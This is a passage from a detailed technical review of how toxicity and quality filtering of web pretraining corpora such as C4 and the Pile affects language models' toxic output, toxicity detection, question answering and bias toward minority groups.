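Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) provide a larger count with a more careful definition in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They distinguish toxic pages, which promote or carry out a harm, from topical pages, which discuss it. For example, a page with instructions for hiding an eating disorder is toxic, while a clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical. They wrote a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort pages this way, and ran it on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table shows the percentage of pages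 in each category; a page can belong to more than one.

| Corpus | Toxic: hate and violence | Toxic: ideology and misinformation | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: illegal activity | Toxic: self-harm | Any toxic | Any topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| C4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| FineWeb | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

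The share of toxic pages in C4 is about half that in the raw crawl. Most of the difference is in sexual content, the main target of C4's word list, and its share of hateful pages is no lower than the raw crawl's. FineWeb, a more recent corpus, has almost as large a share of toxic pages as the raw crawl. Both filtered corpora have a far larger share of topical pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute this partly to quality filters that remove shopping sites, which leaves a larger share of news, health and law pages. Since the samples come from different crawls, the table is not a strict before-and-after comparison.

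The accuracy of these shares depends on how often GPT-4o mislabels pages. Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels (precision), and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they called toxic (recall). But this set deliberately included many harmful pages, and harmless pages are far more common in a random sample. If GPT-4o wrongly flags one harmless page in 100, those errors would account for nearly half of C4's 2.1%.

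On the same 491 pages, Perspective API had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. This was despite the researchers splitting each page into short pieces, using the highest score among them and tuning the threshold. The misses are partly due to differing definitions of toxicity, since the service was not built to find misinformation or advice on buying drugs.

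Mendu and colleagues argue for filters that distinguish promotion from discussion, and trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate GPT-4o's labels. Its overall precision against those labels was 88% and its recall was 81%. For hate and violence, the category toxicity filters are best known for, precision was 59% and recall was 44%, so it missed more than half of those pages. Many of its false alarms were news reports that repeated hateful statements without endorsing them. Better filters seem possible for pornography, but it remains hard to distinguish reports of hatred from expressions of it.

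### How both complaints can hold at one threshold

Loosening a filter spares more harmless text and tightening it catches more harmful text, so it may seem that a filter can't be both too strict and too lenient. But the two errors concern different documents. For a toxicity score s, a threshold t and a group g, they are

wrongly removed: P(s ≥ t | harmless, about or by g)

wrongly kept: P(s < t | harmful)

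A toxicity filter wrongly removes harmless text about or by a group when it scores that text too high, and it keeps harmful text when it scores that text too low. A filter that scores mostly by vocabulary can often make both errors. It may remove an article on same-sex marriage law for containing a listed word, but keep a polite essay on the inferiority of some ethnic group because the essay contains none. C4's word list seems to have made both errors. Dodge and colleagues found harmless documents among those it removed, and Mendu and colleagues found toxic pages among those that remained.

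A filter that looks accurate overall can still remove a large share of the harmless text about a small group. In a hypothetical pool of a million pages, 30,000 are toxic, and a filter catches half of these and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore removes 15,000 toxic pages and 9,700 harmless ones. If 10,000 of the harmless pages are about one group, and the filter removes 2,000 of them because of their vocabulary, that group loses a fifth of its harmless text, while less than 1% of the other harmless pages are removed.

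Discarding fewer harmless pages while also keeping fewer toxic ones requires a more accurate score. A fixed percentage cut, like the one in Apertus, causes additional errors. In this pool, removing the most toxic 5% of pages would discard at least 20,000 harmless ones, even if the score ranked every page correctly. If the pool had 80,000 toxic pages, the same cut would leave at least 30,000 of them.

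### From discarded text to model behaviour

An audit describes only the corpus. Even a close match between a corpus and a model's behaviour is weak evidence that one caused the other without a comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model, which Google had pretrained on C4, to choose between two ethnicities in 294,000 loaded questions. It tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers say they have not shown that the text caused the model's preference. They are less cautious about the word list, which they expect to make models perform poorly on text from and about minorities, a plausible effect that they did not train a model to test.

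Mendu and colleagues also tested six public base models by giving them 10,376 openings taken from web pages. GPT-4o judged about 27% of the continuations toxic, and 76% when the opening was itself toxic. Because they did not control what the models had trained on, the test can't show how much a cleaner corpus would have helped. They leave measuring that to future work.

The share of a group's text that a filter removes is also a poor measure of what a model loses. About 250,000 documents in African American English remain in C4, and an audit can't show whether a model learns the dialect adequately from that many or would have learned it much better from the 440,000 or so that were there before the word list was applied. An audit also can't show how a model changes when a quality filter removes text that scores low because it is specialised. The feature analysis by Longpre and colleagues suggests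 that such a filter would hurt a model on academic and biomedical questions, and their training runs test that prediction directly.

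## Experiments that remove toxic documents

Longpre and colleagues made thirteen filtered versions of C4 and the Pile to measure how toxicity filters affect a model. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and compared these models with ones trained on the unfiltered corpora.

### Thirteen filtered corpora

They applied the same five toxicity thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, to both corpora and made another version of each corpus with C4's word list. They used the inverse toxicity filter only on C4.

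Models trained on filtered corpora received as much training as those trained on the full corpus. For every model of this size, Longpre and colleagues list 88,064 training steps, each on 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, for a total of about 185 billion tokens. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion tokens, so a model trained on it stops before completing one epoch, as do the models trained on C4 filtered at thresholds of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. Only the models at 0.5 (171 billion tokens) and 0.3 (137 billion) had to repeat text, and the model at 0.3 needed only about 1.35 epochs. The Pile has 157 billion tokens, so all models trained on it repeated some text, and the one with the strictest filter went through its corpus almost twice.

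The researchers measured toxic generation in three ways. For the first two, they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective API scored 0.5 or higher, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. For the third, they averaged the share of toxic continuations for prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. The overall figure for toxic generation is the mean of the percentage changes in these three measures.

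Each toxicity detection test followed 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The test score is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. Two of the four tests come from DynaHate.

### Results on C4

The table shows how each model compares with the one trained on unfiltered C4. All changes are percentages of that model's scores.

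| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
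| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any entry on the word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

Removing the worst 2.3% of the text did not reduce toxic generation. Removing the worst 5% reduced it by 9%, but most of that came from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, with overlapping margins of error. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same filter reduced toxic generation by only about 4%, from 84.6% to 81.1% of toxic prompts and from 41.8% to 40.3% of non-toxic ones. A large reduction required removing a lot of text that Perspective API scored below 0.5, meaning more likely harmless than toxic. Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, removed another 15% of the corpus.

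The changes in toxic generation are close to the changes in the corpus's mean toxicity score. Assuming again that the documents in each band lie at its midpoint, the five thresholds lower the mean toxicity of C4 by about 4, 10, 25, 39 and 53%, and toxic generation fell by 0, 9, 24, 35 and 52% respectively. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the 52% figure combines three measures that fell by 35, 53 and 69%. The inverse filter fits less well, because it raises the mean by only 8% but raised toxic generation by about 16%.

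Toxicity detection got worse at each stricter threshold, but only slightly until the strictest, 0.3, where it fell by 5.2%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, the collection that people wrote to fool a classifier. Scores on its two tests fell by 8% and 10%, compared with 2% on Social Bias Frames and 1% on ToxiGen. Perhaps a model can learn the easier cases from fine-tuning examples alone, but must have seen a wider range of abusive text in pretraining to recognize the harder ones.

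Toxicity filtering also hurt question answering, which has little to do with abuse. The strictest filter lowered scores by 3.8% on questions based on Wikipedia and 4.4% on questions based on other web text, while scores on academic questions hardly changed. (The later conference version gives an average loss of 2.7% for the 0.5 threshold, but this appears to be the 0.3 result in the wrong row.) Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from having less training data. That can't explain much of the loss at thresholds of 0.9 or 0.7 if all models trained for the same number of steps, because those models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one without repeating any. They may have done worse because the remaining text was less varied.

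The inverse filter improved detection on all four tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who need a model to detect toxic material. They also suggest that pretraining should aim for good detection and leave reducing toxic output to later methods. The reason the filter also improved question answering is less clear. With 8% of the text removed, a model trains on only about 8% more of the remaining text in the same number of steps. The more toxic documents in C4 also had better quality scores, so pages with almost no toxicity may include a lot of dull or repetitive text. If so, the inverse filter partly worked as a quality filter.

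### How much of this could be noise

The researchers couldn't afford to repeat their runs, so each result comes from a single pretrained model. An unplanned comparison gives some idea of the noise, because the toxicity and quality-filter experiments report different scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4. On Social Bias Frames, the unfiltered model scored 91.2 in one set of results and 93.1 in the other. This test doesn't use Perspective API, so the difference probably comes from a second round of pretraining or fine-tuning.

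The 1.9-point gap is almost as large as the inverse filter's whole gain on that test, where it scored 93.2. The two unfiltered averages differ by only about 0.2%, because the other three detection scores were lower in the second set. Measured against the second set, the inverse filter improves detection by 1.5% instead of 1.4%, and the strictest filter reduces it by 5.1% instead of 5.2%. The choice of set matters more for the 5% cut, whose reduction in toxic generation shrinks from 9% to about 5% because the second set has a lower starting figure for the prompts about gender, race and religion.

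The order of the results is better evidence than any single result. On both C4 and the Pile, average detection fell each time the threshold became stricter. If filtering had no effect and the scores were random, six models would fall in that order once in 720 attempts. Removing enough toxic text therefore very likely harms detection, but the difference between a loss of 0.7% and one of 0.9% is not meaningful.

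### Weaker effects on the Pile

| Documents removed from the Pile | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 99.1% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Any entry on the word list | 70.7% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

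At the strictest threshold, the filter removed about the same share of the Pile and C4, but it reduced toxic generation much less on the Pile. The difference is largest for toxic prompts. The share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 88.9% to 78.5% on the Pile, and from 84.6% to 55.0% on C4.

Long documents may be the reason. The average document in the Pile is 2.4 times as long as in C4, and one score for a whole book is a poor measure of its worst pages. If the service scored only the opening of a document, it could have missed those pages. The word list, which checks every word, did better on toxic prompts in the Pile than any of the five thresholds. It brought the figure down to 76.1% and removed less text than the strictest threshold. On C4, the word list did worse than the classifier, since removing 21% of the corpus with it achieved about as much as removing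 14% by toxicity score.

### Stricter filters on a cleaner corpus

Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar experiment, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They filtered C4 with Perspective API at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 and pretrained models of 1.4 billion parameters for 300,000 steps each. They started from the standard C4, already filtered with the word list, in which only 0.6% of documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. In the copy that Longpre and colleagues used, 24% of the text scored above 0.5. The word list must account for part of this gap, and the two teams may also have prepared long pages differently for scoring. A threshold of 0.2 removed only 15% of the documents in DeepMind's experiment, so thresholds from different experiments are not comparable.

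The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, followed by the loss on three kinds of held-out text. Low-toxicity text has a toxicity score below 0.1, and high-toxicity text has a score of at least 0.5.

| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Loss, low toxicity | Loss, high toxicity | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
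| No filter | 100% | 16% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The mildest filter seems to offer a good tradeoff. It reduced toxic generation by more than a quarter on toxic prompts and by more than a third on non-toxic ones, while raising loss on low-toxicity text by only about 1%. Very few documents scored above 0.5, so nearly all the documents it removed were rated probably harmless by Perspective API. As with the larger cuts in C4, the improvement can't have come only from removing plainly abusive pages.

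The model trained with the strictest filter had about as high an overall loss as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a narrative passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, which would have suggested that the model had repeated its smaller corpus too often. A possible explanation is that fiction is scarce among documents that score below 0.05. Toxicity detection also got worse. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for a small classifier that used the model's internal representations.

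Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. They sampled up to four continuations and kept the first one that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. For the model trained on unfiltered C4, this reduced the figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts to 31% and 5%, lower than the strictest training filter achieved. Combining the two methods reduced them to 8% and 1%. Filtering the output needs no new pretraining, but each answer takes more computation.

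### Text about and by minorities

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether toxicity filters make a model worse at handling text from and about minorities, an effect Dodge and colleagues had expected from C4's word list. They compared how much each filter raised a model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups, and on tweets in African American and White-aligned English.

Filtering raised loss for every group, and most for marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on text about the women than on text about the men. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), and filtering raised its loss the most. The unfiltered model already had a much higher loss on African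 American English (5.53) than on White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

Loss can hide a severe bias, as the researchers show for output filters. Suppose that a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives a text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

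A filter that blocks 99% of texts about women and nothing else has ε = 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046, even though the model has almost stopped writing about women. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems affect other methods, including training-data filtering. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

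In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied other ways of making models less toxic. According to Welbl and colleagues, that study also found more damage to African American English than to White-aligned English. Longpre and colleagues report that steering a model's output with a toxicity classifier did the most damage to its predictions of text from underrepresented communities. Output filters and similar methods may reduce toxic generation more than training filters do, but they don't avoid the classifier's bias.

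### Checking the scores with human readers

Because Perspective API had both filtered the data and scored the results, Welbl and colleagues also asked people to judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model.

Models with lower average scores from Perspective API generally had lower average toxicity ratings from humans too, so the improvement from filtering isn't just an artefact of the classifier. But after strong filtering, or a combination of methods, people considered most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

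Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 1% is toxic, just 45% of them are correct, because there is so little toxic text left to flag. Below some level, a further drop in the toxicity score may mean only that the model mentions certain groups less often.

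The human ratings also cast doubt on a difference between dialects. When the researchers prompted the most strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective API found at least one toxic continuation for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. The human raters saw no clear difference, but they rated only 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

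### Filtering without shrinking the corpus

In a more recent test, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic text without reducing the amount of training data. They removed every example with a toxicity score above 0.25 and replaced it with clean text. They used models trained on this filtered text as a comparison for their own method, *IF-GUIDE*, which finds the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output and penalises the model for predicting them. The four models had between 160 million and one billion parameters, and each trained for four epochs on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText.

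The toxicity filter reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by 40 to 46%, and filtering by word list reduced it by 24 to 30%. The toxicity filter also lowered LAMBADA accuracy for all four models, by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, even though the researchers had excluded toxic passages from the test. A smaller corpus can't have caused this drop. Validation loss improved very slightly, but the held-out text also had toxicity scores below 0.25, so it resembled the filtered training data.

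Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to filter the data and to score the output. For the Pythia model with one billion parameters, they also scored the same continuations with a second classifier, which specialises in detecting insults that avoid rude words. With the second classifier, the benefit of the toxicity filter fell from 40% to 27%, while the benefit of the word list, which is unrelated to Detoxify, fell only from 24% to 19%. Part of the decline must come from the classifiers' different definitions of toxicity, but the toxicity filter's larger decline suggests that using one classifier for both jobs exaggerates the filter's benefit.

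They also tried to find the responsible documents directly, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document raises the probability of a given output, here a collection of toxic continuations. Removing up to 10% of the corpus by this estimate reduced the smallest model's toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. So documents that raise the probability of toxic output aren't easy to pick out, at least with this method. Many of the high-scoring documents scored high because of common words and punctuation.

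As in the DeepMind experiment, adjusting the model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data. Reward-augmented decoding uses a second model to adjust the probabilities of the next token in favour of harmless text. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, it reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 59% to 14%, compared with 36% for the toxicity filter.

### Toxic and ordinary prompts

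If models continue a prompt in the manner of the documents it resembles, filtering should matter most for toxic prompts. All three experiments report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, but the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is a poor basis for comparison. It is already near 90% for toxic prompts, so it can hide a large improvement in single continuations. If P is that chance and all prompts of a kind are equally risky, the chance for a single continuation is

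q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25)

The table applies this to the strictest filter in each experiment and, for Coalson and colleagues, to the Pythia model with one billion parameters.

| Experiment | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | Non-toxic prompts, before | Non-toxic prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, C4 | 7.2% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Longpre and colleagues, the Pile | 8.4% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
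| Welbl and colleagues, C4 | 7.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Coalson and colleagues, OpenWebText | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

These estimates are rough because prompts of the same kind vary in risk. They suggest that filtering reduces toxic continuations by a broadly similar proportion for toxic and non-toxic prompts. On C4, for example, Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter cut them by 56% for toxic prompts and 59% for non-toxic ones. The account based on context predicts roughly this result, because removing a share of the abusive documents reduces the odds of an abusive continuation by the same factor for every prompt. The absolute reduction is therefore larger for prompts that were riskier before filtering.

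The prompt still affects toxicity more than most of these filters do. After a toxic prompt, both of Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered models were more likely to write something toxic than the unfiltered models were after an ordinary prompt. The same is true of the filtered Pythia model. Only the DeepMind filter, which discarded 78% of the documents, reduced the risk after a toxic prompt to roughly that of an unfiltered model after an ordinary one.

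## Experiments that remove low-quality documents, or the best ones instead

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 by quality, using the classifier from their audit. It scores each document from 0 (most like Wikipedia and books) to 1 (least like them). Four filters removed the lowest-quality documents, with cutoffs at scores above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. An inverse filter removed the highest-quality documents, those scoring below 0.5.

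Each model again trained on about 185 billion tokens. The two mildest filters left enough text to do this without repetition. Removing either the worst 27% or the best 27% of the data meant training for about 1.1 epochs on what remained, and removing 54% meant training for about 1.8.

### Question answering

The table compares each model, in percent, with one trained on all of C4. Contrast sets are test questions that researchers rewrote slightly by hand, often to change the answer.

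| Questions | Best 27% removed (inverse filter) | Worst 9% removed | Worst 16% removed | Worst 27% removed | Worst 54% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −5.0 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Web | −4.5 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Books | +2.1 | −2.2 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Biomedical | −2.2 | +6.1 | +3.7 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Academic | −2.7 | +6.4 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Common sense | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.2 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
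| Contrast sets | −6.4 | +6.1 | +4.9 | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| Average | −3.1 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

Removing the worst 9% of C4 helped most. Each stricter filter raised the corpus's average quality score further, but the model's results did not improve with it. More than half of the gain disappeared when the filter removed another 7%. Repetition can't explain this, because that model was still trained on no text more than once. The additional 7% may have contained something useful, or the model trained with the mildest filter may have done well by chance. Still, a model trained on less than half of C4 did at least as well on average as one trained on all of it.

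### Equal cuts from both ends

Two of these models are directly comparable because each was trained on 73.3% of C4. Removing the worst 27% raised the average by 1.2%, while removing the best 27% lowered it by 3.1%. The middle 47% of C4 was in both training sets and made up almost two thirds of each, so the 4.3-point gap comes from the documents they didn't share.

This gap hardly depends on the unfiltered model, because an unusually good or bad result from that model would shift both changes by about the same amount. The gap is also large for these experiments. When Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, dropping its Common Crawl pages (also 27% of the corpus) lowered the average by 4.8%, the largest loss. Dropping its social, Wikipedia, academic or code text changed the average by 0.4% at most. The quality score therefore very likely tracks something that matters for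 these tests, which the inverse filter was meant to check.

It is tempting to conclude that losing good documents does more harm than losing bad ones does good, because 3.1 is more than 1.2. That comparison does depend on the unfiltered model. Write b for everything the two cuts have in common, such as luck in the unfiltered run or the cost of losing any 27% of the text, and d for the effect of choosing one end over the other:

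change after removing the worst = b + d

change after removing the best = b − d

| Measure | Worst 27% removed | Best 27% removed | Shared part, b | Effect of the end, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | +1.2% | −3.1% | −0.95% | 2.15% |
| Toxicity detection | +1.2% | −0.9% | +0.15% | 1.05% |
| Toxic generation | +11.1% | +9.7% | +10.4% | 0.7% |

If removing a random 27% of C4 would also have lowered question-answering performance by about 1%, the best and worst documents matter equally. A model trained on the remaining 73% would have helped to settle this, but Longpre and colleagues didn't train one.

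*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used such a control on very small models. Dropping the toxic sentences (3.39% of the corpus) clearly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Dropping an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance by about as much but reduced bias less, so the harm came from losing text of any kind and most of the benefit from losing toxic text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared a quality filter with random selection by training several sizes of Gemma 3, a Google model, on 172 billion tokens chosen each way from the same web datasets. The filtered data gave significantly better results on eight common tests. That supports a real benefit from filtering, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from having fewer of the worst documents or more of the best.

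The two cuts may also be less equal than they look. The audit in the conference version of Longpre and colleagues' paper found that high-quality documents in C4 are 1.2 times the average length and low-quality ones 0.6 times. If the 27% is a share of documents and these ratios hold for the two groups removed, the inverse filter removed about 32% of the text and the ordinary filter about 16%. I don't expect this to explain the whole gap, since the model trained with 54% of the data removed still beat the unfiltered one.

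One pair of runs also can't show whether the result holds for another classifier, a less filtered corpus or a much larger model. Model size may matter a great deal, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that, with enough compute, training without a filter works best.

### Which questions gained and lost

Results on academic and biomedical questions improved by 6.4% and 6.1% at the quality filter's mildest threshold, and they fared better than results on most other questions. The audit had suggested that the filter would hurt a model on these questions, because specialist text scores low.

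These two results overlap, because three of the four biomedical datasets are also in the academic category. All three consist of school science questions, which ordinary web pages can help a model to answer. The low scores for specialist text also came from the Pile, which has whole collections of research articles, whereas the filter ran on C4, where the worst 9% may contain few such articles. Removing specialist text can hurt a model, since one trained on the Pile without its biomedical articles did 5.8% worse on biomedical questions.

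Scores on questions about books fell by between 2.2% and 6.7% when the quality filter removed the worst documents, and rose by 2.1% when the inverse filter removed the best ones. This is odd because the classifier's reference texts include books. The category contains only one dataset, NarrativeQA, and its scores are erratic. On the Pile, they rose by 3.8% after Longpre and colleagues removed legal text, and by 1.0% after they removed the books themselves. The trend on C4 is more convincing than any single result, since scores fall almost steadily from the model trained without the best documents to the one trained on only the best 46%. Perhaps the classifier gives informal stories and dialogue on the web low quality scores because they look so unlike an encyclopaedia.

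The inverse filter, which removes the documents rated best, considerably reduced performance on questions based on Wikipedia and other web text, while removing the worst documents barely changed it. Longpre and colleagues infer that performance on these questions depends more on including the best text than on excluding the worst. But a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia gives high scores to text that resembles the source of the Wikipedia questions, so the documents it rates best may partly be those most similar to the test material.

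Newer classifiers have a similar problem. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, hid 35 benchmark samples among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked the whole set with several quality classifiers. The DCLM-Baseline classifier put every sample from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can alone raise its "educational" score past the threshold. An inverse filter built on either kind of score would discard much of the text most like the tests, so the drop in test scores would exaggerate the harm to general ability.

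It would still be possible for low-scoring text to be plainly worse, in the sense of being noisier and harder to learn from. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, propose a test for this. Suppose one model trains on a supposedly clean dataset and another on a dirty one. The clean data is better conditioned, in their terms, if

loss of the clean model on dirty text ≤ loss of the dirty model on dirty text

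This can happen only because training is imperfect. A perfectly trained model would always do best on the distribution it had learned.

The researchers first tried it on artificial noise, by randomly reordering the tokens in a varying share of documents. Models trained on data with fewer scrambled documents mostly predicted the more scrambled data better than models trained on that data directly. The researchers found no such pattern when they sorted real web text with a quality classifier. They conclude that the classifier's scores mostly capture similarity in style or subject. If so, removing the lowest-scoring documents removes certain styles or subjects along with any noise, which may explain why models do worse on some questions.

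The questions a model gets worse at should then depend on the classifier, and they seem to. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, compared test models trained on 350 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and school science, while DCLM gave better results on common-sense questions.

### Toxicity detection improved

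In the same experiments, removing low-quality text made models slightly better at detecting toxicity, as both the numbers and the main text show. The caption of the results table states the opposite in both versions of the paper, but this is probably a copying error, because the caption is nearly identical to the one for the toxicity filters.

| Removed from C4 | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation | Toxic generation, second baseline |
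|---|---|---|---|
| Best 27% | −0.9% | +9.7% | +4.4% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst 9% | −0.1% | +7.3% | +2.8% |
| Worst 16% | +1.1% | +10.4% | +5.0% |
| Worst 27% | +1.2% | +11.1% | +6.0% |
| Worst 54% | +1.8% | +9.6% | +3.9% |

The last column compares the same models with the unfiltered model from the toxicity experiments, whose published scores differ slightly.

Nearly all of the gain in detection came from DynaHate. On its harder test, the score rose from 83.5 for the unfiltered model to 86.6 for the model trained without the worst 54% of documents, while the scores on Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen rose by less than half a point. Using the second baseline changed the detection results little. The strictest filter then improved detection by 1.6% instead of 1.8%, and the inverse filter reduced it by 1.1% instead of 0.9%.

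### Why toxic generation may have risen

Models generated more toxic text whether the filter removed the worst documents or the best ones. All five filtered models were more toxic than either unfiltered model on both kinds of prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. Without filtering, 41.8% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 44.8% after removing the worst 27% of the data and 44.3% after removing the best 27%.

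Part of the published increase is probably due to the baseline, because this unfiltered model had the lower figure on prompts about gender, race and religion (3.4% against 3.9%). Using the higher figure roughly halves the increases. The amount of text removed also made little difference, since removing six times as much raised toxic generation only from 7.3% to 9.6%. A baseline that is too low would produce this flat pattern, because it would add a similar amount to every measured increase.

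Such a shift seems to have affected another test. On the Pile, all nine models with a source removed did at least 2.5% worse on web questions than the full model, including the one that lost only 1% of the corpus. It seems more likely that the full model did unusually well on these questions than that every source was so valuable for them. For toxic generation, though, a few percent of the increase remains with either baseline, mostly on non-toxic prompts.

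The relation between quality and toxicity scores could explain some of the remainder for the ordinary filters. In C4, high-quality documents have about 1.1 times the average toxicity and low-quality ones about 0.9 times, according to Longpre and colleagues. If the worst 27% have 0.9 times the average, removing them raises the corpus's mean toxicity by

(1 − 0.267 × 0.9) / 0.733 − 1 ≈ 3.6%

That is a sizable part of the 6% increase over the second baseline. Detection also improved, as it did when Li and colleagues added toxic text to a clean corpus.

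But the same calculation predicts that removing the best 27% of documents should lower mean toxicity by 3.6%, yet toxic generation rose in that case too. Toxicity detection also got worse, so the inverse filter did not simply act like adding toxic text.

If the two ends of the quality scale are equally large and have 0.9 and 1.1 times the average toxicity, the middle must be about average. The published averages therefore do not support the idea that the most toxic documents lie in the middle and become concentrated when either end is removed.

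A more plausible explanation is that the inverse filter removes calm, encyclopaedic text that teaches a model to continue ordinary openings harmlessly. Gao and colleagues found that giving a model Wikipedia's address makes its output less toxic, so models evidently associate such sources with harmless text. Removing Wikipedia from the Pile also raised toxic generation by 4.2%. However, removing books lowered it by 6.2%, although the classifier rates both sources highly. Books in the Pile are about six times as toxic as Wikipedia. The effect of removing the highest-rated text would then depend on how much of it resembles an encyclopaedia and how much resembles a novel. Nobody has published that breakdown for C4, so the explanation remains a guess.

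Having less training data is unlikely to have caused the increase in toxic generation. Toxic generation rose even with the mildest quality filter, which left enough text to train without repetition, and it fell with toxicity filters that removed far more text.

### Newer quality filters and toxic output

There seems to be no controlled test from 2025 or 2026 of whether a modern quality filter makes a model's output more or less toxic. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closest, stating that filtering for educational content correlates with lower toxicity, though harmful examples remain in educational datasets. That statement refers to earlier work, and the study did not train models with and without such a filter to test it.

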